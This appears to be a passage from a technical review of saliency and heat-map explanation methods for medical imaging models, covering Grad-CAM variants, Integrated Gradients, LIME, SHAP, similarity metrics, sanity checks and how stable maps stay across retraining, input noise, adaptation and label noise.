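Here *y* is the exponential of the raw output. Ideally, the coefficients *a* would give all three parts equal weight. Lerma and Lucas found errors in the derivation of the formula for *a* and showed that the coefficients are almost constant in practice. For one image, they ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, apart from outliers. With a constant coefficient, the three weights return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2, so the main difference from Grad-CAM is the removal of negative gradients. The formula can also divide by a number close to zero, which can produce extreme coefficients. The most extreme across 10,000 everyday photographs was about −1.4 million.

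LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the method to recordings of voices, states the formula as

map(u, v) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(u, v)) × Aₖ(u, v))

Because the weights follow local differences in the gradient, the method also works on earlier, finer layers. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues merge maps from several layers to combine rough location with detail. Users must then choose which layers to merge and how.

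When a network ends in average pooling, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ give nearly the same map at the last convolutional layer, despite their different formulas, because the gradient there is the same in every cell of a channel. LayerCAM's map is then a class activation map made only from channels with positive weights, which in the example is 6, 2, 0 and 2. The two methods differ more at earlier layers, where the gradients vary from cell to cell.

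### Integrated Gradients

Gradients can miss a feature the model relies on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a score that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole score.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and changing it gradually into the patient's image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

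IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions of all pixels always add up to the model's score for the image minus its score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Computers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5% of its value. They recommend using more if the attributions don't add up to the difference in scores.

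The choice of baseline matters in radiology, even though completeness holds for any baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relied on it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so when a model correctly recognizes a pneumothorax by its dark area, a map computed with a black baseline may leave that area almost blank. A white or blurred baseline would give a different map for the same model.

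Integrated gradients also requires choosing a path from the baseline to the image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path preserves completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions that only this method satisfies.

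### LIME and SHAP

LIME and the general version of SHAP need only a model's outputs, not access to its internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels grayed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
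4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's score from which superpixels are visible.

The fit minimizes

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × (model's score − formula's prediction)²

where D is the distance between a copy and the original image. Copies that resemble the original therefore count most, and σ determines how quickly their influence fades. Each superpixel's coefficient becomes its value on the heat map.

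Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per X-ray. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the distance weighting to make LIME fairly robust to the random choice of copies. But in *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that a new random seed could change the map for the same model and image.

LIME also cannot represent evidence spread over the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies brown-tinted photographs as old, where hiding any one patch does not remove the tint. For the same reason, LIME would be poor at detecting a model that recognizes a hospital by the overall brightness of its scans.

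Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine revealing the superpixels one at a time in a random order. The value of superpixel *i* is the average change in the score when it appears, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

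Here *m* is the number of superpixels, S is a set of them that does not contain *i*, and f(S) is the expected score when only S is visible. The values add up to the image's score minus the expected score when no superpixels are visible.

Fifty superpixels can form about 10¹⁵ sets, so the software has to sample them. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the samples, as LIME does, but replaces the distance weighting with weights that yield Shapley values. To hide a superpixel, the usual approximation fills it with content from other images, which assumes that the parts of an image are independent. The parts of an X-ray are not independent, and combining one patient's left lung with another's right lung may produce an image unlike any in the training data. Chapagai and colleagues used a gradient-based version of SHAP with 50 random NIH X-rays as the background and 100 samples per map.

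Two methods can also disagree without either containing an error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two features. The features have values of 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature half because the score rises only once both have changed from 0 to their actual values. They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

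| Method | What a bright region means | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | Patterns that raise the score are strong here | Color scale |
| Grad-CAM | The same, with weights estimated from gradients | Layer, raw output or probability |
| Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM | The same, using only positive gradients | Layer or layers, how to merge them |
| Integrated Gradients | Changing these pixels from the baseline raised the score | Baseline, path, number of steps |
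| LIME | Showing this patch raises the score in similar images | Superpixels, fill color, number of copies, σ, seed |
| SHAP | Revealing this patch raises the score on average | Superpixels, background images, number of samples, seed |

### Measuring how much a map changes

Explanations are stable when they vary little from model to model. Researchers call this repeatability when the models share an architecture but are trained separately, and reproducibility when the architectures differ. To measure either, they need a numerical score for how similar two heat maps are.

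Overlap is the easiest measure to interpret. It is computed as intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells highlighted in both maps divided by the number highlighted in at least one. Suppose two maps each have 20 of 100 cells highlighted and share 12 of them. Together they cover 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 cells, so the IoU is 12/28, or about 0.43. Two random maps of this size would share about four cells, so their IoU would be about 4/36, or 0.11.

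The IoU expected by chance depends on how much of the image each map highlights. If two maps each highlight 80 of 100 cells at random, they share about 64, and their IoU is about 64/96 = 0.67. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) counts every cell above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as highlighted. Diffuse maps can exceed that value almost everywhere and get a high IoU for that reason alone. Highlighting a fixed share of cells, such as the top 20%, avoids this problem.

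Rank correlation needs no cutoff. It ranks all *n* cells of each map by brightness, takes the difference *d* between each cell's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

The rank correlation between two heat maps is 1 if they rank the cells in the same order, about 0 if the maps are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. Changing the color scale has no effect. However, the order of the many unimportant cells affects the result far more than the order of the few bright cells that a doctor would notice.

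The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows and averages the results:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

For each window, μ is a map's average value, σ² is its variance, and σ₁₂ measures how the two maps vary together. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero and make SSIM equal 1 wherever both maps are blank. If each map has one small spot that touches a tenth of the windows, and no window contains both spots, the other 80% of the windows score 1. The average is about 0.8 even though the maps highlight entirely different regions.

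Elangovan and Ting also measure how far the center of a map moves. They define the center as the average position of all cells, weighted by brightness, and divide the distance between the two maps' centers by the image's diagonal. On a 10 × 10 grid, a shift of one cell is a displacement of 0.07. This measure can miss large changes, because a map with one spot between the lungs can have the same center as a map with a spot in each lung. They therefore also report the change in entropy, which shows whether a map has become more concentrated, and the ordinary correlation between the two maps' cell values.

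Some researchers combine several measures. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, studied software that adjusts a model to a new hospital's images without using labels. They compared maps from before and after the adjustment with an Explanation Stability Index:

ESI = [SSIM + cosine + (ρ + 1)/2 + IoU + (1 − KL) + (1 − EMD)] / 6

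Cosine similarity compares the maps cell by cell. KL and EMD measure how differently the maps distribute their brightness, and EMD also accounts for how far the brightness has to move. Both are scaled to between 0 and 1. An unchanged map has an index of 1, but unrelated maps score well above 0. For two maps whose cells hold random values between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity is about 0.75 and the rank term about 0.5. An index of 0.8 therefore does not mean 80% agreement. Reporting the index for maps of different patients alongside it would help readers interpret it.

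### Why a stable map can be useless

Heat maps can get the best possible stability scores without containing any information about a diagnosis. For example, a method that marks the same spot in the middle of every image, regardless of the model or the patient, produces identical maps, so IoU, rank correlation, SSIM and ESI are all 1 and the displacement is 0.

Milder forms of this problem occur in practice. Bansal and colleagues studied SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image to make them cleaner. The maps of one network became up to 1.4 times as similar to the gradient maps of a differently trained one as the number of copies grew. In the study by Bahumanya and colleagues, an adjustment that lowered AUROC by an average of 0.134 still had an ESI of 1.000, because it left the network's feature layers, and therefore the maps, unchanged.

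Stability is therefore separate from plausibility (looking right to an expert) and faithfulness (reflecting what the model used). The earlier example of a pneumothorax model that relies on the chest drain shows that a heat map can have some of these properties without the others.

| What the map highlights | Stable | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same central spot in every image | Yes | Sometimes | No |
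| The pneumothorax, outlined by a separate program | Yes | Yes | No |
| The drain | Yes | No | Yes |

A faithful heat map can also be unstable. If a retrained model relies on a different region, such as the edge of the lung, its map should change. The instability then comes from the model, and an attribution method that hid it would be worse.

To test stability, researchers change one thing, such as the seed, and compare the maps. Plausibility is commonly measured by the hit rate, the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside an expert's outline of the finding. A fixed point over the heart would score well for an enlarged heart, so researchers need to compare the map's hit rate with that of such a point. Even a perfect hit rate would not establish faithfulness. *RISE* (2018) points out that human judgment cannot determine whether an explanation is the true cause of a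 model's decision.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* proposed the deletion test to measure a heat map's faithfulness. A program removes pixels from the image in order of importance, starting with the brightest on the heat map, and records the model's probability as it does so. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve of probability against pixels removed, and lower is better.

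| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

In this invented example, the map identifies pixels that affect the model's output much faster than random selection does. The insertion test instead adds the most important pixels to a blank or blurred image, and a larger area under the curve is better.

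The two tests can favor different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion gives better scores to maps that sharply pick out small regions, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps use images close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a score may fall because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, not because the removed pixels were evidence. They could not find an empirical test that separated this effect from faults in the model or the attribution method. Blacking out part of a chest X-ray could even raise the score for pneumothorax, since the patch might resemble air. Repeating the test with blurred or average-colored patches would show how much the result depends on the replacement.

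### The weight-randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested attribution methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and computing a new map after each step. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels to test whether a map depends on the link between images and diagnoses.

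Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the weight test. Guided Backpropagation, which follows only positive gradients back to the pixels, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. The maps from these two methods hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Such outlines can look plausible because anatomy also has edges.

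For Integrated Gradients, rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began, but it stayed high when calculated on the attributions' absolute values. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. A doctor who saw only the map could mistake it for a real explanation. Grad-CAM's SSIM also stayed high, close to that of the two methods that failed, perhaps because its coarse, smooth maps tend to look alike.

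Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on their chest X-ray models. The average rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 after they randomized the DenseNet-121's final layer, and −0.006 after they also randomized the last block of layers. The first result follows almost directly from the formula for the class activation map, because random values had replaced the weights w_k. Passing therefore shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A method that generated new random noise each time would also pass, although it would fail a deletion test.

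## How much heat maps change with the input, the training run and the method

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers should change its heat maps. The changes that occur in a hospital are smaller, such as a slightly noisier X-ray, the vendor retraining the model, or an update that switches the attribution method.

### Small changes to the image

A trustworthy heat map changes when the model's output changes and stays the same when it doesn't. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested seven attribution methods against both requirements. They used 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert, 202 of them for the tests and the rest for training and validation. For each test X-ray, an optimization program searched for tiny pixel changes that would either flip the model's output while keeping the heat map as it was, or keep the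 output while pulling the map toward a square in the top right corner.

Both searches succeeded. In the first, AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the models scored almost every healthy patient above almost every diseased one. The old and new maps still had an SSIM of 0.76 to 0.88. In one example, the probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1% to 2% while the maps stayed much the same. In the second, AUROC remained at 0.88, but the new maps resembled the square (SSIM 0.65 to 0.94) more than they resembled the original maps (0.32 to 0.54).

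Zhang and colleagues summarize each test with the prediction-saliency correlation, which measures how closely the size of the change in the output tracks the size of the change in the map. A value of 1 would mean that the two always change together. The highest values were 0.26 in the first test and 0.13 in the second. These low values tell us little, because the program was designed to change one without the other. The more important result is that such small alterations were enough to do this. The tests also represent a worst case, since ordinary noise isn't optimized to mislead.

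Rescaling may explain part of the first result. A class activation map adds up to the model's score minus a constant, so a drop from 67.1% to 2% must make the map dimmer overall. Overall dimming doesn't affect the correlation, however, because it compares only how each map distributes its brightness.

The researchers also tested a vendor's prototype on altered X-rays. They had no access to its internals, so they optimized the alterations on three models of their own. The prototype's AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% across four findings, while the SSIM between its maps for the original and altered X-rays stayed above 0.88. With a fall of this size, many outputs may have changed only slightly, and for those patients a similar map would be correct.

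Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and tried to pick the altered image in each pair. One was right 44.8% of the time and the other 23.3%, which Zhang and colleagues take as proof that the alterations are hard to see. But guessing would give about 50%, and 23.3% is too far below that to be bad luck. The second radiologist may have seen a difference and mistaken the altered image for the original, or may have left some pairs unanswered, so only the first radiologist's result clearly supports the conclusion.

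*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) used ordinary random noise instead. Its melanoma classifier was trained on HAM10000, an archive of 10,015 skin photographs. Attia and Mukherjee computed a Grad-CAM++ map and an Integrated Gradients map for every training image, added noise too faint to see, computed the maps again and used SSIM to score how closely each new map matched the original. They needed to know which maps to trust because a later step uses them to locate the lesion and repaint the skin around it, so that the classifier stops relying on skin tone. If invisible noise moves the highlighted region, that step might repaint the wrong area.

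A heat map can pass a noise test and still highlight an image artifact. Doctors tend to place a ruler beside lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the photograph predicts melanoma. The maps mostly highlighted rulers until Attia and Mukherjee suppressed the rulers in a separate step. Faint noise doesn't hide a ruler's sharp edges, so a map that marks the ruler can be stable. Retraining on the repainted images cut background-driven errors to little more than a quarter, and the classifier's maps then varied less when the background changed. Some of the earlier variation must have come from the classifier's use of the background, not from the attribution methods.

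Artifacts also affect explanations that name what the model found. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited explanations that refer to lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in retinal photographs. Explanations from a segmentation model located these structures better, but those from a vision-language model were more stable under some artifacts.

### Retraining and changing the architecture

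*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of how retraining changes heat maps. It reports four tests of eight attribution methods, using 10,675 chest X-rays for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia.

The researchers first tested localization by comparing the brightness of each heat map pixel with experts' outlines or boxes. They calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. As a baseline, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into one fixed map and used it for every patient. This map scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Only XRAI, which extends Integrated Gradients by scoring whole regions of the image, did significantly better on both (0.224 and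 0.519). Grad-CAM did not beat the fixed map on either. Networks trained to outline or box the disease scored 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia.

The second was the weight-randomization test. A method passed if its maps before and after full randomization of the network were less similar than its maps of different patients. Guided Backpropagation passed on both datasets, although it had failed in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The results may differ because chest X-rays of different people look alike. Their maps probably do too, which would make this version of the test easier to pass.

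To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained two InceptionV3 networks from different starting weights and compared their maps of the same patients. XRAI's maps had the highest structural similarity index (SSIM), at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, and SmoothGrad's had the lowest, at 0.176 and 0.270. To test reproducibility, they compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, and XRAI's SSIM fell to 0.487 for pneumothorax and 0.754 for pneumonia.

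A method passed these last two tests if its SSIM was above 0.5, the midpoint of the scale. That is a weak standard because mostly blank maps get high SSIM scores, and finely speckled maps can score below 0.5 even when they highlight the same place. The threshold from the weight test would have been better here too, because it would show whether two models' maps of one patient are more alike than one model's maps of two patients.

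The study also compared the maps with the outputs of two separately trained outlining networks, which had an SSIM of 0.976 with each other for pneumothorax. That score is hard for a classifier's maps to match because both networks had learned from experts where the disease was, and because most of a pneumothorax outline is blank, which raises SSIM.

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, applied the four tests to 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. For each of the six methods in both studies, the table lists the datasets on which the method passed.

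| Method | Weight randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pneumonia, arm | None | None |
| SmoothGrad | Pneumonia | None | None |
| Integrated Gradients | Arm | Arm | Arm |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Pneumonia, arm | Arm | None |
| Grad-CAM | Pneumothorax, pneumonia | Pneumonia, arm | Pneumonia, arm |
| XRAI | None | All three | Pneumonia, arm |

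No method met all four criteria in either study, and whether a method passed a test depended heavily on the dataset. Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both sets of chest X-rays but failed it on the arm X-rays, while Integrated Gradients did the reverse. A developer who validates a method on one body part cannot assume it will pass on another.

XRAI was the only method that was repeatable on all three datasets, and the only one that never passed the weight test. Both results may arise because XRAI takes the boundaries of its regions from the image. Two models' maps of the same X-ray therefore share those boundaries, whatever the models have learned. Some of XRAI's repeatability would then come from the X-ray rather than from the models.

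### Many training runs

Arun and colleagues compared only one pair of retrained networks per dataset, which could have been unusually similar or different. In *Signal or noise?* (2026), Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds for each of nine diagnoses, using electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The average AUROC was above 0.95 for all nine diagnoses. The correlation between maps from different seeds ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, and most of the 12 methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Agreement varied most for Grad-CAM (standard deviation 0.39). These results may not carry over to images.

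SmoothGrad resembles XRAI in that its maps were the most consistent but kept some correlation with the originals after the researchers had randomized every layer, as did those of two other methods. Yet in the chest X-ray study, SmoothGrad had the lowest repeatability of any method. The electrocardiogram study, where it scored highest, used aligned heartbeats, smoothed the maps before comparing them and measured correlation instead of SSIM. Any of these choices could have raised its score.

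A random seed controls several things, including a network's starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one of these three. They compared maps only where two equally good networks predicted the same class. On tables of numbers, different starting weights generally caused the most disagreement about which features mattered. On small everyday images, the three sources differed less in how much disagreement they caused. If the same holds for medical images, fixing the starting weights but not the order of the images would not make heat maps reproducible.

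Some imaging studies report much greater consistency. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, trained classifiers to detect foreign objects on chest X-rays and an unwanted view of the heart's outflow tract on MRI scans. Their preferred attribution method, NormGrad, combines the strength of the activations and gradients at each position. Its hit rate over repeated training runs was 0.863 on the X-rays and 0.778 on the MRI scans. Changing the architecture shifted the average hit rate by only 0.001 and 0.005, respectively.

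These small differences show that the hit rate is stable, but the maps themselves may still vary. If two models each hit the target in 86.3% of images and their misses were independent, exactly one of them would hit it in about 24% of images. The task also favors consistency because a button or clip has clear edges and is the entire reason for the label, whereas pneumonia can be diffuse and the model may use signs elsewhere in the image.

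Comparing large regions instead of pixels can also make explanations look steadier. *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* repeated its training 20 times on resampled brain imaging data, with a training set of 10,000, and estimated how much each brain region contributed to predictions of age and gender. It describes these estimates as robust, but small shifts in importance within a region would not affect them, and few clinical datasets are as large as its training set.

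### Changing the attribution method

Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three ended with an AUROC above 0.99. They then measured how much each network's heat maps changed between epoch 8 and epoch 19 of training, first with LayerCAM and then with Grad-CAM++. They included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so no change in the maps could be due to a network correcting a mistake.

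| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, IoU | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

By IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method.

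The choice of measure matters even more than their argument suggests. Under both attribution methods, ranking the three networks by correlation reverses their order by IoU. ResNet50V2, which the paper calls universally unstable, ranks first by correlation in both cases. A likely reason is the low brightness cutoff, which lets diffuse maps reach a high IoU. Two unrelated maps that each exceed the cutoff in 87% of the image would have an IoU of about 0.77. The paper does not report how much of the image exceeds the cutoff, but maps like these would explain how InceptionV3 can have an IoU of 0.777 with a correlation of only 0.220.

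InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is also fragile. The averages give extra weight to rare classes, so tuberculosis, with at most 141 of the images, makes up more than half of each score. On tuberculosis, InceptionV3 had an IoU of 0.775 and DenseNet201 had 0.617. This difference accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead, because the other four classes roughly cancel out. Without the weighting, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which the paper classes as negligible. DenseNet201's unweighted lead under Grad-CAM++ is 0.127, so the two models are better described as nearly tied under LayerCAM and clearly different under Grad-CAM++.

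That difference is puzzling because the InceptionV3 maps came from a layer that, in the standard version of the network, feeds directly into average pooling, and LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ should give nearly the same map there. The gap may come from a detail of the software, such as the extreme coefficients that Grad-CAM++ sometimes produces, rather than from a difference in what the methods measure. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that InceptionV3's parallel pathways are responsible.

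Comparing two epochs also limits what the experiment can show about stability. At epoch 8, training had adjusted only the final layer of each network, and the other layers still had their weights from training on everyday photographs. By epoch 19, training had adjusted all the layers. IoU therefore measures how much fine-tuning changed the maps. It would be perfect for a network that learned nothing after epoch 8, although fine-tuning is meant to change which features a network uses.

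The comparison shows that rankings depend on the method and the measure, and any two versions of a model would be enough to show this. It cannot show whether two finished models trained with different seeds would produce similar maps. It also cannot show that DenseNet201's design makes its maps steadier, because the reported experiment has only one training run for each network. The p-values below 0.001 reflect the number of images and would be just as small if a second run reversed the order.

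### Adapting a model after installation

Test-time adaptation keeps changing a model after a hospital has installed it. Bahumanya and colleagues ran 2,958 adaptations on five networks and two collections of tissue images, using 17 methods, including a control that changed nothing. They applied their Explanation Stability Index (ESI) to Integrated Gradients maps.

| Adaptation method | What it changes | ESI, ResNet-50 | ESI, EfficientNet-B3 | ESI, three transformers | Average change in AUROC |
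|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | Templates for each class, after the feature layers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.134 |
| LAME | The outputs, so that similar images get similar ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | Averages and variances that rescale features inside the network | 0.633 | 0.479 | 1.000 | −0.016 |
| Tent | Scaling settings, to make outputs more confident | 0.895 | 0.482 | 0.999–1.000 | +0.001 |
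| CoTTA | The network's weights, guided by a slowly updated copy | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.980–0.995 | +0.001 |

T3A and LAME have perfect scores because they don't change the network's backbone, the layers that compute its features. But the values in an Integrated Gradients map must add up to a difference in output scores. If T3A changes the output score and the map stays exactly the same, the map presumably still explains the old output, which the pathologist no longer sees.

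Maps like these can hide a loss of calibration as well as a loss of accuracy. Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which AUROC moved by less than 0.02 but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew by more than 0.05. Checking only the AUROC and the heat maps would not have revealed this problem. T3A and LAME produced 51 of the 54 runs.

Two maps of random values would have an ESI between 0.23 and 0.56, depending on how the index scales its two measures of spread. BN-Adapt and Tent both fall within that range on EfficientNet-B3, so their maps before and after adaptation may have had little in common. For Tent and CoTTA, the maps changed even though the average gain in AUROC was only 0.001. Tent's maps also changed more with more updates, as its ESI fell from 0.890 after one update per batch to 0.864 after eight.

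The researchers let adaptation change only the last normalization layers and the final classifier in the transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Most of each transformer therefore stayed fixed. The transformers seem far more stable than the two convolutional networks, but this difference reflects how much of each network the software could change more than it reflects the transformer design.

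Bahumanya and colleagues also checked whether their ranking of the adaptation methods depended on the attribution method. The ranking under Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.56 with the ranking under Grad-CAM and at 0.59 with the ranking under Grad-CAM++. They consider this evidence that the ranking does not depend on one attribution method. However, the agreement is only moderate, and the methods that leave the backbone unchanged probably raise it, because they rank highest whichever attribution method is used.

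### Whether disagreement between methods is a fault

Some disagreement between attribution methods may be expected because they measure different things. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, for example, can divide the credit for a score differently without either being wrong. The electrocardiogram study partly supports this explanation. Two methods that both average gradients between a baseline and the patient's recording had a correlation of 0.96, while correlations between different families of methods were all low. But the methods related to Grad-CAM mostly had correlations below 0.10 with one another, so a shared approach does not guarantee agreement.

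Elangovan and Ting accept much of the reply and argue that it strengthens their case. If LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ measure different things, a good stability score under one is no evidence of stability under the other. Researchers must therefore test several methods before claiming that a model's explanations are stable in general, or limit the claim to the method they tested. This conclusion does not depend on whether Elangovan and Ting ranked the three networks correctly.

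Their further advice to prefer networks like DenseNet201, whose stability is similar under both methods, is less convincing. DenseNet201's stability scores were 0.699 and 0.690, but each score compares maps from the same method at two epochs. The experiment never compared a LayerCAM map with a Grad-CAM++ map of the same patient, so the two methods could be equally stable and still highlight opposite lungs.

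To be usable, a claim of stability has to include the network, the attribution method and its settings, the change that the researchers made, the measure they used and, as a baseline, the score for maps of different patients. These details matter because a software update can switch the attribution method without changing any diagnosis. For InceptionV3's maps of COVID-19 patients, the IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, so a hospital that had checked the LayerCAM maps would have learned little about the Grad-CAM++ maps.

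## Whether noisy labels and small training sets make explanations less stable

In theory, a model trained on few or faulty labels should have less stable heat maps. Data from few patients leave the weights underdetermined, and a network may memorize wrong labels using different image details each time it is trained. Two such networks could then give a patient the same diagnosis based on different parts of the image.

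Researchers have studied memorization and explanation stability separately. Ma and colleagues documented memorization in medical images, and Arun and colleagues found that retraining can change a network's maps. But *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports highly consistent Grad-CAM maps across ten seeds in networks that predict whether people judge an image to be authentic. No published imaging experiment appears to have varied both the noise rate and the number of patients and measured accuracy and heat-map similarity.

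The theory also covers only scattered errors. If the errors are consistent, every network can learn the same wrong sign, and the maps may agree very well. *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) reports a similar effect in networks that classify graphs (sets of connected points). It measured fidelity, or how much the output changes when the parts marked as important are removed. Fidelity fell substantially when 20% or fewer of the labels were wrong. It gradually recovered as that share rose above 50%, apparently because the networks had learned the reversed labels from the same features.

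### Maps from noisy or small image datasets

Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct imaging evidence on label noise in *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*. They trained transformers on 27,132 chest X-rays in three classes and 100,000 tissue patches in nine classes, after randomly changing up to 90% of the labels. Accuracy fell on both datasets as noise increased. They also drew maps for noise rates of 10%, 30% and 60% using Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights from all layers into one map per image.

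On the tissue patches, the maps looked messier as the noise rate rose. On the X-rays, they were scattered at every noise rate and did not clearly worsen. The reverse might be expected, because the X-ray labels were harder to learn from. At 60% noise, each wrong label is three quarters as common as the right one with the three X-ray classes, but less than a fifth as common with the nine tissue classes.

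The paper shows only two test images per dataset, so this contrast may be due to chance. It gives no similarity score and doesn't compare maps across seeds, so the messy maps may still be stable from one training run to the next.

*Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization* (Pasa, Golkov and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest imaging comparison for training-set size. They trained a small network on X-rays from about 83 patients in one US county, and again on X-rays from about 660 patients in three combined collections. AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.925. In gradient maps for one patient with tuberculosis, the map from the network trained on more data is cleaner and more focused on the diseased area. They conclude that localization improved more than AUROC did.

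That conclusion rests on a single patient and one network of each kind. The AUROC comparison is also doubtful, because each network had its own test set and a network might learn to recognize one of the added collections, which contained only patients with tuberculosis.

### Sample size in brain-scan models

Sadil and Lindquist (2026) measured the effect of sample size properly in brain scans, though with regression weights instead of heat maps. In *From maps to models*, they repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 10,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. On each sample, they trained a ridge regression to predict traits such as fluid intelligence from 4,950 connections between brain regions. They then compared the weights from different samples using an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

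With 1,000 people, agreement between weights from different samples did not exceed 0.5 for any trait. With 10,000, it exceeded 0.5 for 72% of traits but never exceeded 0.75. (The paper's discussion gives a lower maximum of 0.4, which contradicts its results section.) Ridge regression always gives the same weights for the same data, so this variation comes entirely from who was in the sample, and fixing the random seed would not remove it.

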